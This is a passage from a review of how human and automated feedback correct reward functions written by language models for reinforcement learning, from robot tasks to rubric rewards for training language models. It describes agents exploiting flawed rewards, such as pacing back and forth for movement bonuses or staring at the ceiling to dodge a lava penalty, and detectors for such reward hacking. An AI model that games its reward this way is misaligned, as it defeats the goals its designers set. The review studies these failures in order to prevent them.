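Written feedback can clarify an ambiguous task description. Xie and colleagues used Text2Reward to train the four-legged Ant robot to lie down. The description didn't specify which way up, and the robot learned to lie in a position they did not want. They wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", GPT-4 rewrote the reward function, and the next agent lay down correctly. Training statistics would not have revealed the fault, because the first agent's behavior matched the description.

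A remark can also help when the reward describes the right task but agents can't learn from it. In Stack Cube, a robot arm has to grasp a cube, place it on another and let go without knocking it off. When GPT-4's prompt for the first draft included a worked example, two rounds of remarks could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The functions written without an example improved less, which Xie and colleagues attribute to weaker first drafts. Someone who sees only the video can report that the arm never lets go of the cube, but can't tell that the code rewards all the stages at once, as GPT-4's drafts without an example tended to do.

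Two limitations weaken this trial's evidence. The researchers wrote the remarks themselves, and people who design rewards for a living know which details of a failed attempt to mention, so the trial doesn't show how well people without that expertise would do. The researchers also didn't have GPT-4 rewrite the functions without a remark for comparison. Drafts from the same prompt vary so much that some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

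Eureka's trial with typed remarks shows more clearly what a person can add. Ma and colleagues used only typed remarks to train one simulated humanoid to run, and used the best reward function from the automated search to train another. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then watched videos of both in random order. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with remarks, which ran a bit slower but had a safer and more stable gait. Since the success metric measured only distance, an automated search would have ranked the preferred runner lower. The trial covers only one behaviour, though.

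### How does a remark become code?

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of remarks. The researchers hired annotators through Upwork, a freelancing website, to watch simulated robot arms and comment in their own words. The annotators gave 116 remarks in 35 sequences of two to four, across five environments. Each remark could correct the robot, add a wish or change the task.

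Remarks like these are hard to use on their own. One annotator asked for a ball to "start further back", and in the next round wrote "no, get it to the center". The second remark doesn't mention the ball or its starting position. ROSETTA first has GPT-4o rewrite the new remark as a full instruction, using the earlier remarks and a record of what the robot did. In this case, the instruction was to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back. GPT-4o then divides the task into stages, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, writes the reward code.

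Even when a comment is clear, the language model still has to choose the numbers in the reward function. After an annotator wrote "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", the new code subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeded 0.02, though the annotator had given neither number. If the penalty were too small, the robot would still move too fast, and if it were too large, the robot might learn not to move at all.

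Annotators were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old one after 86% of the remarks. Srivastava and colleagues also gave remarks to Eureka and Text2Reward, allowed each system one round, and had the annotator choose among the resulting videos. ROSETTA did much better than the other two when the remark changed what the task required, but the three systems performed about equally well when it only corrected how the robot did the same task. Removing ROSETTA's follow-up checks on the code also made no difference for these corrections, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the checks were a distraction. Passing the remark to the model may therefore be enough for a plain correction.

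Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude about correcting first drafts. Each comparison began with the benchmark's hand-written reward, so the first remark in a sequence was not about a function written by a language model. The annotators also picked their favourite from several trained agents after each remark, so some of their satisfaction may have come from having a choice.

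In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) tested feedback from a model instead of a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews video of each trained agent from several angles and describes what is wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revises the reward. Video can show faults that the total reward doesn't show, such as a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its back legs.

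People took part only at the end of the ROOT study, when they compared finished videos of three behaviours: a sideways crab crawl, a spider-like creep and a canter. They preferred ROOT's agents to those from five other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, not counting ties. The low end of that range is practically an even split, and Sadikoglu and colleagues don't report how many people voted.

The study suggests that a description of the video contains information that training statistics lack. Three other models that can interpret video rated how well ROOT matched the requested behaviour. Without its record of earlier experiments, ROOT averaged 2.80 out of 5. When the researchers also removed the comments on the videos, its average fell to 1.84.

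### How does a choice between videos become code?

Some behaviour is easier to recognise than to describe. Older methods for learning from choices train a neural network to predict which of two clips a person will prefer, and then use its output as the reward. This takes a great deal of data. Even teaching a robot to press a button can require more than 10,000 comparisons. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning), have a language model turn the choices into reward code instead. One round has five steps:

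1. The model writes reward functions from the task description and the environment code until it has six that run.
2. The system trains an agent with each function and records a video of it.
3. A person picks the best video and then the worst of the other five.
4. The system looks up the two reward functions behind those videos and puts them in the prompt, labelled as good and bad. It adds the values that their components took during training, the training records of earlier winners, and another model's account of how each winner differed from the one before.
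5. The model writes six new functions.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

The person's reason gets lost between steps 3 and 4. Suppose two humanoids are learning to jump. The winning function rewards height and an upright torso, and the losing one rewards height and fast leg movement. The person chose the first humanoid because it pushed off with both feet, but neither function measures that. A reader of the code could reasonably infer that the person likes an upright torso, so the model might increase that reward. The next six humanoids would stand straighter, but whether any of them pushed off with both feet would depend on luck or on what the model had already learned about jumping.

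People who can only choose between videos also can't ask for something that none of the videos shows. If one draft in 20 produced a two-footed jump, a round of six would include at least one about 26% of the time, and all 30 drafts in a search would include one about 79% of the time. Someone giving written feedback could ask for the jump after the first video. People who can only choose also can't report that the best of six videos is still bad.

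The two videos may also differ mainly by chance, because ICPL trains only one agent per reward function. On the simulated hopping robot described earlier, differences between reward functions seemed to explain little of the variation in results. If the same holds for ICPL's tasks, the good and bad labels will sometimes reflect luck in training.

### Does choosing between videos work?

Yu and colleagues first tested ICPL with synthetic preferences. A program, rather than a person, picked the agents with the highest and lowest scores on the task's success metric, and GPT-4 received only the information about which functions had won and lost. On the five tasks that Yu and colleagues later used with people, the final scores averaged 27.4% higher than when GPT-4 wrote 30 functions without feedback.

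ICPL also scored roughly as well as a version of Eureka that wrote six functions per round and was given their scores. GPT-4 seems to have done almost as well with the best and worst examples as with exact scores, at least when those examples were chosen without mistakes.

ICPL did far better than three older preference-learning methods, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons, but its use of choices explains little of that gap. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, the best older method scored 0.3, GPT-4's functions scored 9.5 without any feedback, and ICPL scored 13.2. GPT-4 had the task description and the environment's code, which the older methods lacked.

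Yu and colleagues' experiment with real people was much smaller, with seven volunteers who had no experience of the tasks. Five gave feedback on the tasks below, and the other two worked on a humanoid that had to jump like a person. The table compares the volunteers' results with those of 30 functions written without feedback. Standard deviations are in brackets, and for the Quadcopter a score closer to zero is better.

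| Task | No feedback | Volunteers' choices | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.0410 (0.32) | −0.0183 (0.29) | 55.4% |
| Ant | 9.350 (2.35) | 11.142 (0.37) | 19.2% |
| Humanoid | 8.306 (1.63) | 8.392 (0.53) | 1.0% |
| Shadow Hand | 9.476 (2.44) | 10.740 (0.92) | 13.3% |
| Allegro Hand | 23.876 (7.91) | 24.134 (6.52) | 1.1% |

Yu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4%, although the rows of their table average 18.0%. More than half of that improvement comes from the Quadcopter, where the scores differ by a small fraction of their standard deviation. Without the Quadcopter, the average is 8.7%.

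Even that may not be due to the volunteers. They worked with GPT-4o, while the synthetic experiment used an older version of GPT-4. The "No feedback" figures are the same as in the synthetic experiment, so they apparently came from the older model. If so, the volunteers' scores include any benefit from using the newer model. The scores also seem to be for the function that did best on the success metric, not the one whose video the volunteer liked most. When no metric exists, a person would have to rely on their own final choice.

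The jumping task suits this form of feedback better, because nobody had a formula for a human-like jump. Early agents raised one leg and pushed off with the other. Later agents lowered the upper body first and jumped with both legs. Yu and colleagues recruited another 20 volunteers to judge the methods and report that a clear majority preferred this jump to one produced without feedback. The model evidently found a suitable change without being told the reason for the choices. The request to jump "like a real human" may have helped, since the model could draw on what it knew about how people jump. A more unusual preference would be harder to infer.

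Video can also leave out essential information. Yu and colleagues excluded a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the video whether it had followed them.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines human feedback with an evolutionary search over reward functions. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such methods assume a fixed task, whereas the annotators in their own trial often changed what they wanted.

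### When should a person write the code?

A person who already has a reward function can give it to the model as a first draft. Ma and colleagues tried this on several Dexterity tasks, starting Eureka's search from the function the benchmark's researchers had written. On every task they chose, the search produced a better function than both the researchers' original and the one from the ordinary version of Eureka.

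Eureka did better than its ordinary version when it started from a human-written reward function, even if that function performed poorly. It also beat the human function itself, but this is weaker evidence that the human code was useful, because a search that keeps its best function should rarely end with a worse one than it started from. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying which variables matter but less good at turning them into a reward. If so, a rough function that includes the right variables could be a useful start, even if its numbers are wrong.

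Providing a starting function requires the most expertise if somebody has to write it from scratch, but almost no effort if the project already has one. Nobody has to watch videos. However, Eureka still needed a success metric to choose among the revisions, so a starting function can't replace human judgement on a task such as jumping naturally.

There is much less evidence on direct edits. None of the trials in this section had people edit a generated function, and ARM-FM's log has no before-and-after results for the change in Meta-World. The user studies described earlier suggest that people find it hard to judge a reward function by reading it, and that tuning its weights by hand can take many rounds.

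A direct edit still has the clear advantage of making exactly the change the person intended. Suppose a DoorKey agent gets a reward of 0.02 per step for holding the key, twice the limit worked out earlier, and stands still to collect it. A person who knows the limit can change 0.02 to 0.005. If they type "stop standing still" instead, the model might reduce the reward, or it might instead add a penalty for not moving, and the agent could then walk in circles with the key.

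### Can human feedback make a reward worse?

Feedback can do harm if it rewards the wrong behaviour. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, tested this in simulated driving on a four-lane motorway. They added a feedback score to the reward at each step, then trained an agent on the result. The feedback came from three sets of rules that stood in for people: one balanced, one aggressive and one they call conservative.

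Nazir and Banerjee also tested whether a language model could detect the bias, but only with the aggressive rules. They gave a small model from Mistral the details of each step and the feedback score. If the model judged the score biased, it suggested a replacement.

| Feedback | Average reward per attempt | Average length, out of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced rules | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| Aggressive rules | 9.0 | 10.2 |
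| "Conservative" rules | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Aggressive rules, with flagging by the model | 28.5 | 40.0 |
| The model's own feedback, without the rules | 28.5 | 40.0 |

The agents trained on biased feedback lasted for fewer steps because they crashed. The biases Nazir and Banerjee tested were too large to support their conclusion that even minor biases can do serious damage. The balanced rules gave +2 for making no lane changes and −2 for making three, and both biased sets reversed these scores. The "conservative" rules also penalised braking before a possible collision and rewarded accelerating, which a cautious person would be unlikely to recommend. The experiment shows that nearly reversed feedback is harmful, but not how much a mild preference for speed or caution would matter.

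The result for flagging is also hard to interpret. The balanced rules, the flagged feedback and the model's own feedback all produced an average reward of exactly 28.472. The agents probably drove the same way, so the test couldn't distinguish a careful repair of the feedback from a rough one. Since the model did equally well without input from the rules, flagging was no better than ignoring the biased adviser. Flagging might do better if the person knew something the model didn't, but this experiment didn't test that.

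Nazir and Banerjee changed scores at individual steps, not reward code. A bad remark that adds a term to the code could do similar damage, because the term applies in every attempt until somebody removes it. A bad choice between videos may be easier to recover from, because ICPL keeps its earlier winners in the prompt and the person compares the winning videos from all five rounds at the end.

Good feedback can also produce a bad reward if the model misreads it. Srivastava and colleagues found that ROSETTA sometimes returned the previous function almost unchanged when a remark was worded unusually. The agent then had a high success rate because the code still measured success at the old task. Errors could also carry over from one round to the next, since the prompt included the previous reward function.

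In another case, an annotator asked for the robot to push a ball along the table instead of picking it up. The code rewarded getting the ball to a particular point and only mildly discouraged opening the gripper. The agents that scored well picked the ball up and placed it there. The annotator preferred an agent that pushed the ball weakly and had a success rate of zero. Overall, the agent that annotators preferred had the highest success rate of those available in only 66% of cases. Anyone who gives a remark should therefore watch the next agent too, even if its measured success has improved.

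### Has anyone compared the forms fairly?

None of these studies compares the four forms of feedback on the same task with equal human effort. The studies also differ in who gave the feedback and how the researchers judged the result.

| Trial | Who gave the feedback | Amount of feedback | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, remarks on Stack Cube | The researchers | Two rounds on each of six functions | Success rate |
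| Ma and colleagues, remarks on a running humanoid | Somebody watching the agent | One remark per trained agent | Votes by 20 people |
| Ma and colleagues, hand-written start | Reinforcement-learning researchers | One complete function per task | Success rate |
| Yu and colleagues, choices | Seven volunteers new to the tasks | Up to 49 comparisons per search | Task score, or votes for the jumping task |
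| Srivastava and colleagues, remarks | Hired annotators | 116 remarks, each followed by a choice of videos | Annotators' satisfaction and success rate |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues, remarks | A model | No human feedback during the search | Task score, ratings by models, and human votes |

Ma and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used a running humanoid, which is the closest thing to a shared task. In Ma and colleagues' study, the humanoid ran more slowly with remarks, but most viewers preferred it. In Yu and colleagues' study, its score was 1% higher with volunteers' choices than without feedback. These results don't show that remarks work better, because Yu and colleagues did not report a vote on how their humanoid ran.

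Equal effort would need a careful definition. In ICPL, a person watches six agents for each best-and-worst choice, so a full search of five rounds requires 30 training runs. Eureka's version with remarks trains one agent per remark, so a person could give six remarks for the same computing as one round of choices. But writing a useful remark may take longer than picking a video, and a person who can't explain what looks wrong may have nothing to write.

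The trials still give some reason to match the form of feedback to the fault. If a person can name what is wrong, a remark is probably the best thing to try first. One sentence was enough to correct the Ant that lay the wrong way up, whereas choosing between drafts would have helped only if another draft had made the Ant lie the right way up. Choices make more sense when people disagree with the success metric but can't describe what they want, as with the jumping humanoid. It is worth supplying an existing reward function whenever there is a metric to check the revisions against, and a direct edit suits a fault already traced to a particular line.

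People can also combine these forms. ROSETTA's annotators typed a remark and then chose among several agents trained on different versions of the new reward. The remark gave the model a reason, and the choice let the annotator reject versions in which the model had misunderstood the remark. Nobody has measured how much each step contributed, but choosing takes little time once the agents are trained.

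## Can automated checks replace the human corrector?

A person who corrects a reward function notices a problem and tells the model what to change. Researchers have tried to replace that person in three ways: a second language model reviews the code, a script reports on a training run, or the system writes several drafts and keeps the one that trains best. Each has improved on unchecked first drafts, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the checking.

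### A second model reviews the code

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and check reward functions for Minecraft. The agent in their main test starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has to find diamond ore without dying in lava. GPT-4 first explains its reasoning in comments at the top of the code. A critic, also GPT-4, then checks whether the code does what the comments describe, meets the format requirements and fits the facts of the game. If the critic finds a fault, GPT-4 rewrites the function and the critic reviews it again, up to three times.

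This review happens before training. After training, another GPT-4 prompt, the trajectory analyser, uses the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts to suggest what the next version of the reward function should reward or punish. Li and colleagues tested the critic and the analyser separately. Their agent had already learned to play by imitating recorded games, so the first row shows its performance before any training on a reward.

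| Training | Found diamond ore | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 55.6% |
| Reward function with no checks | 35.1% | 58.2% |
| With the critic | 40.5% | 49.3% |
| With the trajectory analyser | 43.1% | 47.8% |
| With both | 45.2% | 45.2% |

Training on the unchecked reward function left the agent slightly worse than it was before training. The critic added 5.4 percentage points and the analyser added 8.0, but together they added only 10.1, so they probably fix some of the same faults. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results varied between runs, so the 2.1-point gap between using the analyser alone and using both could be chance.

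Li and colleagues give an example of a fault that a critic is well suited to catch. The code might penalise the agent for being near "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava". The function would run, but the penalty would never apply.

The analyser dealt with faults that would be much harder to find by reading. One early function rewarded movement, and the agent moved back and forth to collect the reward. GPT-4 changed the function to reward unvisited places. The agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent then learned to stare at the ceiling or the floor, where it couldn't see any. GPT-4 restricted how far it could look up or down, and the agent learned to turn left or right and keep searching. The first and third of these revisions closed loopholes in earlier versions of the reward.

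The system also fixes the size of every reward. Success is worth 1, death is worth −1, and any intermediate signal is worth 0.1 or −0.1 per step, so GPT-4 chooses only the sign. This does not prevent flooding. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 at every step forever gets a discounted total of 10, ten times the reward for success. Given these values, the back-and-forth movement is to be expected.

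### A script reports on the training run

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, replaced the reviewing model with a script. In their system, CARD, GPT-4 writes one reward function and then revises it twice. After a training run, the script reports how the success rate, the total reward and each reward component changed over time, much as Eureka's reward reflection does. It also prints sample steps from the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward for GPT-4 to compare.

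CARD can also reject a revised function without training on it. It keeps attempts from earlier runs, each marked as a success or a failure, and recalculates their rewards under the new function. Ideally, every successful attempt should earn more per step than every failed one:

lowest average reward among successes > highest average reward among failures.

Sun and colleagues accept a function if it gets the order right in more than 80% of cases. Otherwise, the system skips training and shows GPT-4 the mistake.

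They average over steps because a successful attempt often ends early, while a failed one has more time to collect small rewards. But averaging can hide flooding. Suppose a DoorKey function gives 0.02 for each step forward and 1 for reaching the goal. One agent reaches the goal in 20 steps, and another walks in circles for 300. Both move forward on three steps out of four. With γ = 0.99, the successful attempt is worth about 1.1 in total and the failed one about 1.4, so training favours walking in circles. Per step, however, the successful attempt earns about 0.055 and the failed one about 0.005, so the function passes the check. The training report could still reveal the problem, but only after a training run has been wasted.

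The test also needs at least one success and one failure. If the agent has never finished the task, for example because the reward is too sparse, there are no successes to compare with the failures. And although CARD doesn't need a ready-made reward, someone still has to define success.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each. CARD matched or beat Eureka and Text2Reward on all of them, and matched or beat the expert-written reward on ten. It used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. The comparison included a version of Text2Reward's code that Sun and colleagues say people had improved. This may not be a direct test of human against automated correction, because the human-feedback trials described earlier used different tasks and it is unclear how much correction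 this code contained.

More revision did not always help. Sun and colleagues compared one, two and three rounds on nine tasks. A third round clearly improved two of the harder tasks, but success fell considerably on two others, pressing a handle sideways and turning a tap. A system that revises automatically therefore needs to keep its earlier versions and compare them, as Eureka does.

As before, crashes need almost no human correction. CARD runs each function on a short test and requests a new function if the test fails. When Sun and colleagues ran Text2Reward's prompt with a later version of GPT-4, 48% of the functions failed to run, far more than the roughly 10% in Xie and colleagues' audit. This difference is a reason not to rely on any single error rate.

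### Choosing the best of several drafts

A system can also choose among several reward functions without diagnosing their faults. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote three independent reward functions. The researchers trained an agent on each for 500 attempts, a short test called a probe run, and then trained a new agent for 3,000 attempts on the one that did best. On DoorKey-8×8, this produced the 92.3% success rate mentioned earlier. Compared with using a single draft, it raised success from 31.2% to 60.1% on KeyCorridor and from 15.8% to 24.3% on UnlockPickup.

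Selecting a draft by its success rate doesn't require explaining failures, so a wrong explanation can't affect the choice. But selection can't repair a fault that all three drafts share, and if no probe run produces any successes, the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Revising with a diagnosis

The main trials in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested a more ambitious method. Haiku wrote a function, and the researchers gave it a probe run of 500 attempts. If the agent succeeded in at least 95% of attempts, they kept the function. Otherwise a script applied these rules and passed any warning to Haiku, along with the old code and the results:

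| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean reward below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, with a gain of less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 attempts |

Haiku could revise the function up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 attempts. The probe runs were too short for the stall warning to ever appear.

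The hacking rule can also flag partial progress as cheating. Suppose an agent reliably collects 0.3 for the key and 0.4 for the door but hasn't yet learned to reach the goal. Its mean reward is 0.7 and its success rate is zero, so it gets the same warning as an agent walking in circles.

With this method, the success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the reward a person had written. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate rose from 58.3% to 97.6%. On LavaGap, the method improved on the first drafts, but its 54.4% success rate was still lower than the 64.4% achieved without reward shaping.

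### How much of the gain comes from the diagnosis?

Besides its warnings, the prompt for revisions contained a short fixed list of common faults that the prompt for first drafts lacked. The list told the model not to add per-step bonuses, mistake action numbers for directions, or make bonuses too small, and it ended with the advice "Use position-based progress tracking." The researchers therefore removed the warnings, and then the list as well. The table shows average success rates, mostly over ten runs.

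| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| First draft, trained for 4,500 attempts | 57.9% | 54.8% | Not reported |
| Best of three drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% | 24.3% |
| Revised using metrics alone | 68.6% | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Revised using metrics and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% | Not tested |
| Revised using metrics, the list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% | 24.3% |

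On KeyCorridor, asking the language model for a better function and giving it only the success rate and mean reward worked about as well as no shaping (11.7%). Adding the fixed list raised success by 59 points, with a 95% interval of 32 to 84. Adding the warnings raised it by another 16 points, but that interval runs from −14 to 47, so the warnings may not have helped.

The study's own example of a successful revision also supports this. The DoorKey-8×8 draft described earlier, which rewarded the agent for holding the key, had 29% success in its probe run. Haiku removed that reward and added one for moving further right than before, and success rose to 67%. The next version reached 78%. None of these results would have triggered a warning under the published thresholds, because success was too high for the first two rules and the probe runs were too short for the third. However, the fixed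 list given to Haiku included an instruction not to use per-step bonuses.

Extra training does not fully explain the improvement. The probe runs bring the refined method's total to as many as 4,500 attempts, and training on a KeyCorridor first draft for that long raised success to 54.8%, still well short of 86.7%. This comparison favors the first draft, because the refined method discards the agents from its probe runs and trains its final agent from scratch for only the usual 3,000 attempts.

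The 86.7% may be too high. For other experiments, the researchers repeated the method on KeyCorridor at its default settings five times, with three to five runs each. The averages were 71%, 55%, 53%, 40% and 35%.

The small number of repeats also makes it hard to judge the individual rules. In one test with three runs per setting, removing the hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, and the researchers concluded that the warning was probably causing needless revisions. But removing the stall warning lowered success from 71% to 18%. That warning could never appear, so removing it changed nothing in the procedure. A difference of 53 points can therefore arise by chance, and the apparent harm from the hacking warning, only 28 or 29 points, could also be chance.

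### Does revision help when the first draft gets the same advice?

A fairer comparison gives both sides the same information. Three models wrote first drafts using the fuller prompt described earlier, which also contains general advice about typical faults. Each then revised the same drafts with the help of probe runs and warnings. Each row of the table covers ten pairs of runs.

| Model and task | First draft | After revision | Change (95% interval) |
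|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

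None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without it, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Revision may still have had an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten pairs improved and the other six tied. The significance test calculates how often a difference this large would appear if the sign of each change were random. Four changes can have 16 combinations of signs, and only two (all positive or all negative) are as one-sided as the actual result, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Multiplying by six for the correction gives the reported value of 0.75. With only four pairs that changed, the test could not have found a significant effect, however large the improvements were. For the other two models on KeyCorridor, the intervals include both a large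 benefit and a large loss.

A simple search did as well as the diagnosis. Haiku wrote two functions with the fuller prompt, and the researchers kept the one that did better in a probe run. Haiku then wrote two revisions of it using the metrics but no warnings, and the researchers ran full training with the best of the four. This used the same number of model calls and training attempts as the diagnostic method. Success averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, against 94.6% with the diagnosis, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 46.5%. Neither difference was statistically clear.

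### Can a person correct the prompt once?

These results suggest that a person can put their knowledge of typical faults into the prompt once, instead of correcting the same mistake in each draft. This costs little to try. The researchers estimate that all the model calls for the comparisons with the fuller prompt cost $9.49.

The advice in such a prompt can closely resemble a human correction. The fixed list's advice to track progress by position is a more general version of the human advice for ARM-FM's KeyCorridor, and Haiku received the list's version without anyone looking at its draft.

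The researchers still had to work out what to put in the list by examining failed reward functions. Those came from the same family of grid tasks, so the list may suit those tasks better than others. Its ban on per-step bonuses would not suit a running robot, which usually gets a reward for speed at every step. A general list also can't include a preference that nobody has stated yet, such as wanting a humanoid to run without hopping.

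The model also does not always follow the advice it is given. ARM-FM's critic had a checklist but still missed the problem with the dropped key in UnlockPickup. A written checklist can reduce how often people need to make corrections, but a person may still need to check whether the model followed it.

### When the check itself needs correcting

The hacking rule, which issues a warning when mean reward is above 0.5 and success is below 20%, failed completely on HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no finishing point, so the software recorded every attempt as unsuccessful, while mean reward on HalfCheetah was around 2,000. Haiku therefore received the warning after every probe run, however well the robot moved, and responded by deleting useful terms from the reward function.

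The final scores don't show how much damage the faulty diagnosis did. HalfCheetah averaged 2,040 with it and 2,190 with first drafts, but the standard deviations were 685 and 405, so the gap could easily be chance. Hopper scored slightly higher with the faulty diagnosis, at 525 compared with 485. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the researchers' inspection of the revisions.

They replaced the rule on these tasks with one that compares the two halves of a probe run. It gives a warning if the average reward in the second half is less than 90% of the first-half average, or differs from it by less than 5%. They also wrote a new prompt with advice about speed and stability. The false hacking warnings stopped, but performance didn't clearly improve. HalfCheetah averaged 2,215 and Hopper 472, each over six runs.

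Nobody had to correct an individual reward function here, but people had to discover that the rule was wrong and write another. A faulty rule can do more damage than a single bad remark because the system applies it to every draft. Before a new rule directs revisions, it would be sensible to test it on a few agents whose behaviour somebody has watched.

### Does human correction work better on the same tasks?

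ARM-FM and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* both used tasks called UnlockPickup, BlockedUnlockPickup and KeyCorridor, but comparing their results does not establish that human correction explains ARM-FM's higher scores. According to ARM-FM's published log, its agent solved UnlockPickup after a person pointed out the missing event, whereas automated refinement reached only 24.3%. But ARM-FM's agent also came close to a perfect score on BlockedUnlockPickup, where nobody corrected the reward machine, while the agents in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* stayed below 1% on that task with every method.

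The studies differ in too many ways to attribute these gaps to the corrector:

| | ARM-FM | *When LLM Reward Design Fails* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the rewards | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Reward format | Reward machine, with the current stage given to the agent | Python function, with no stage given to the agent |
| What the reward code could read | The whole grid | The agent's partial view and a few extra fields |
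| Training algorithm | DQN | PPO |
| Length of full training | 10 million steps | 3,000 attempts |
| KeyCorridor layout | S3R3, with three rows of rooms | S3R1, with one row |
| Training runs per result | 3 | 10 |

DQN estimates the value of each action and can reuse old experience many times, while PPO adjusts the policy directly from recent attempts. ARM-FM's agents also had much more experience to learn from. For 3,000 attempts to add up to 10 million steps, each would have to last more than 3,300 steps, but attempts at these small grid tasks normally end within a few hundred. The longer training may have mattered a great deal on BlockedUnlockPickup. ARM-FM's version of KeyCorridor, however, was larger and probably harder.

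The reward functions written by people in the 2026 study are better evidence that the training conditions matter, because they achieved only 18.9% on UnlockPickup and 0.8% on BlockedUnlockPickup. Under the same conditions, a person's remark on Haiku's draft might not have done much better than these complete reward functions. A fair comparison of the correctors would start from the same faulty drafts, have people revise some copies and software revise the others, and train every agent in the same way. It would also count the time people spent writing the checks and making individual corrections.

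## Does the same hold when the reward trains a language model?

Language models also write the rewards that train other language models. Here the policy is the model being trained, an attempt is its answer to a question, and the model usually receives one reward, after it finishes the answer. The reward may come from an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a known correct one, or from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. It may also come from a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model (the judge) applies to the answer.

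Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Training then replaces each answer's reward r with

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes nothing, but the relative sizes of a reward's parts still matter. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

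### What do the three faults look like here?

Suppose a program has to return the largest number in a list, and a language model writes a test that expects 8 for the list [3, 8, 5]. A faulty program that starts at zero and keeps any larger number passes this test, but it returns 0 for [−4, −2]. The tests lack a case with only negative numbers, much as the first UnlockPickup machine lacked a move for dropping the key. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives the model being trained a signal of progress, but if nine tests in ten use positive numbers, the faulty program still receives a reward of 0.9.

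| Fault or feature | Answer checker | Unit tests | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Rejects "20.0" when the key says "20" | No test for some kind of input | Omitted criterion |
| Progress signal | Partial credit for a close answer | Credit for each test passed | Credit for each criterion met |
| Badly scaled value | A near miss earns almost as much as the right answer | Many easy tests outweigh one hard test | Minor criteria outweigh essential ones |

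Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example of a rubric that GPT-4o wrote for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. In one version of their method, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The table applies the paper's weights to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and warns about correcting too quickly, but shows no working.

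| Criterion, shortened | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 0.3 | No | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
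| **Reward** | | **0.45** | **0.49** |

The safer answer, B, wins narrowly. If GPT-4o had left out the last criterion, A would have scored 0.55 and B 0.39, and training would have favoured the dangerous dose. A person could fix that rubric by adding the missing criterion or by doubling the weight on the recommended dose. Doubling the weight would give A 0.44 and B 0.50. As with the robot arm that grasped an object and stopped, a person can't tell from the bad behaviour alone which correction to make.

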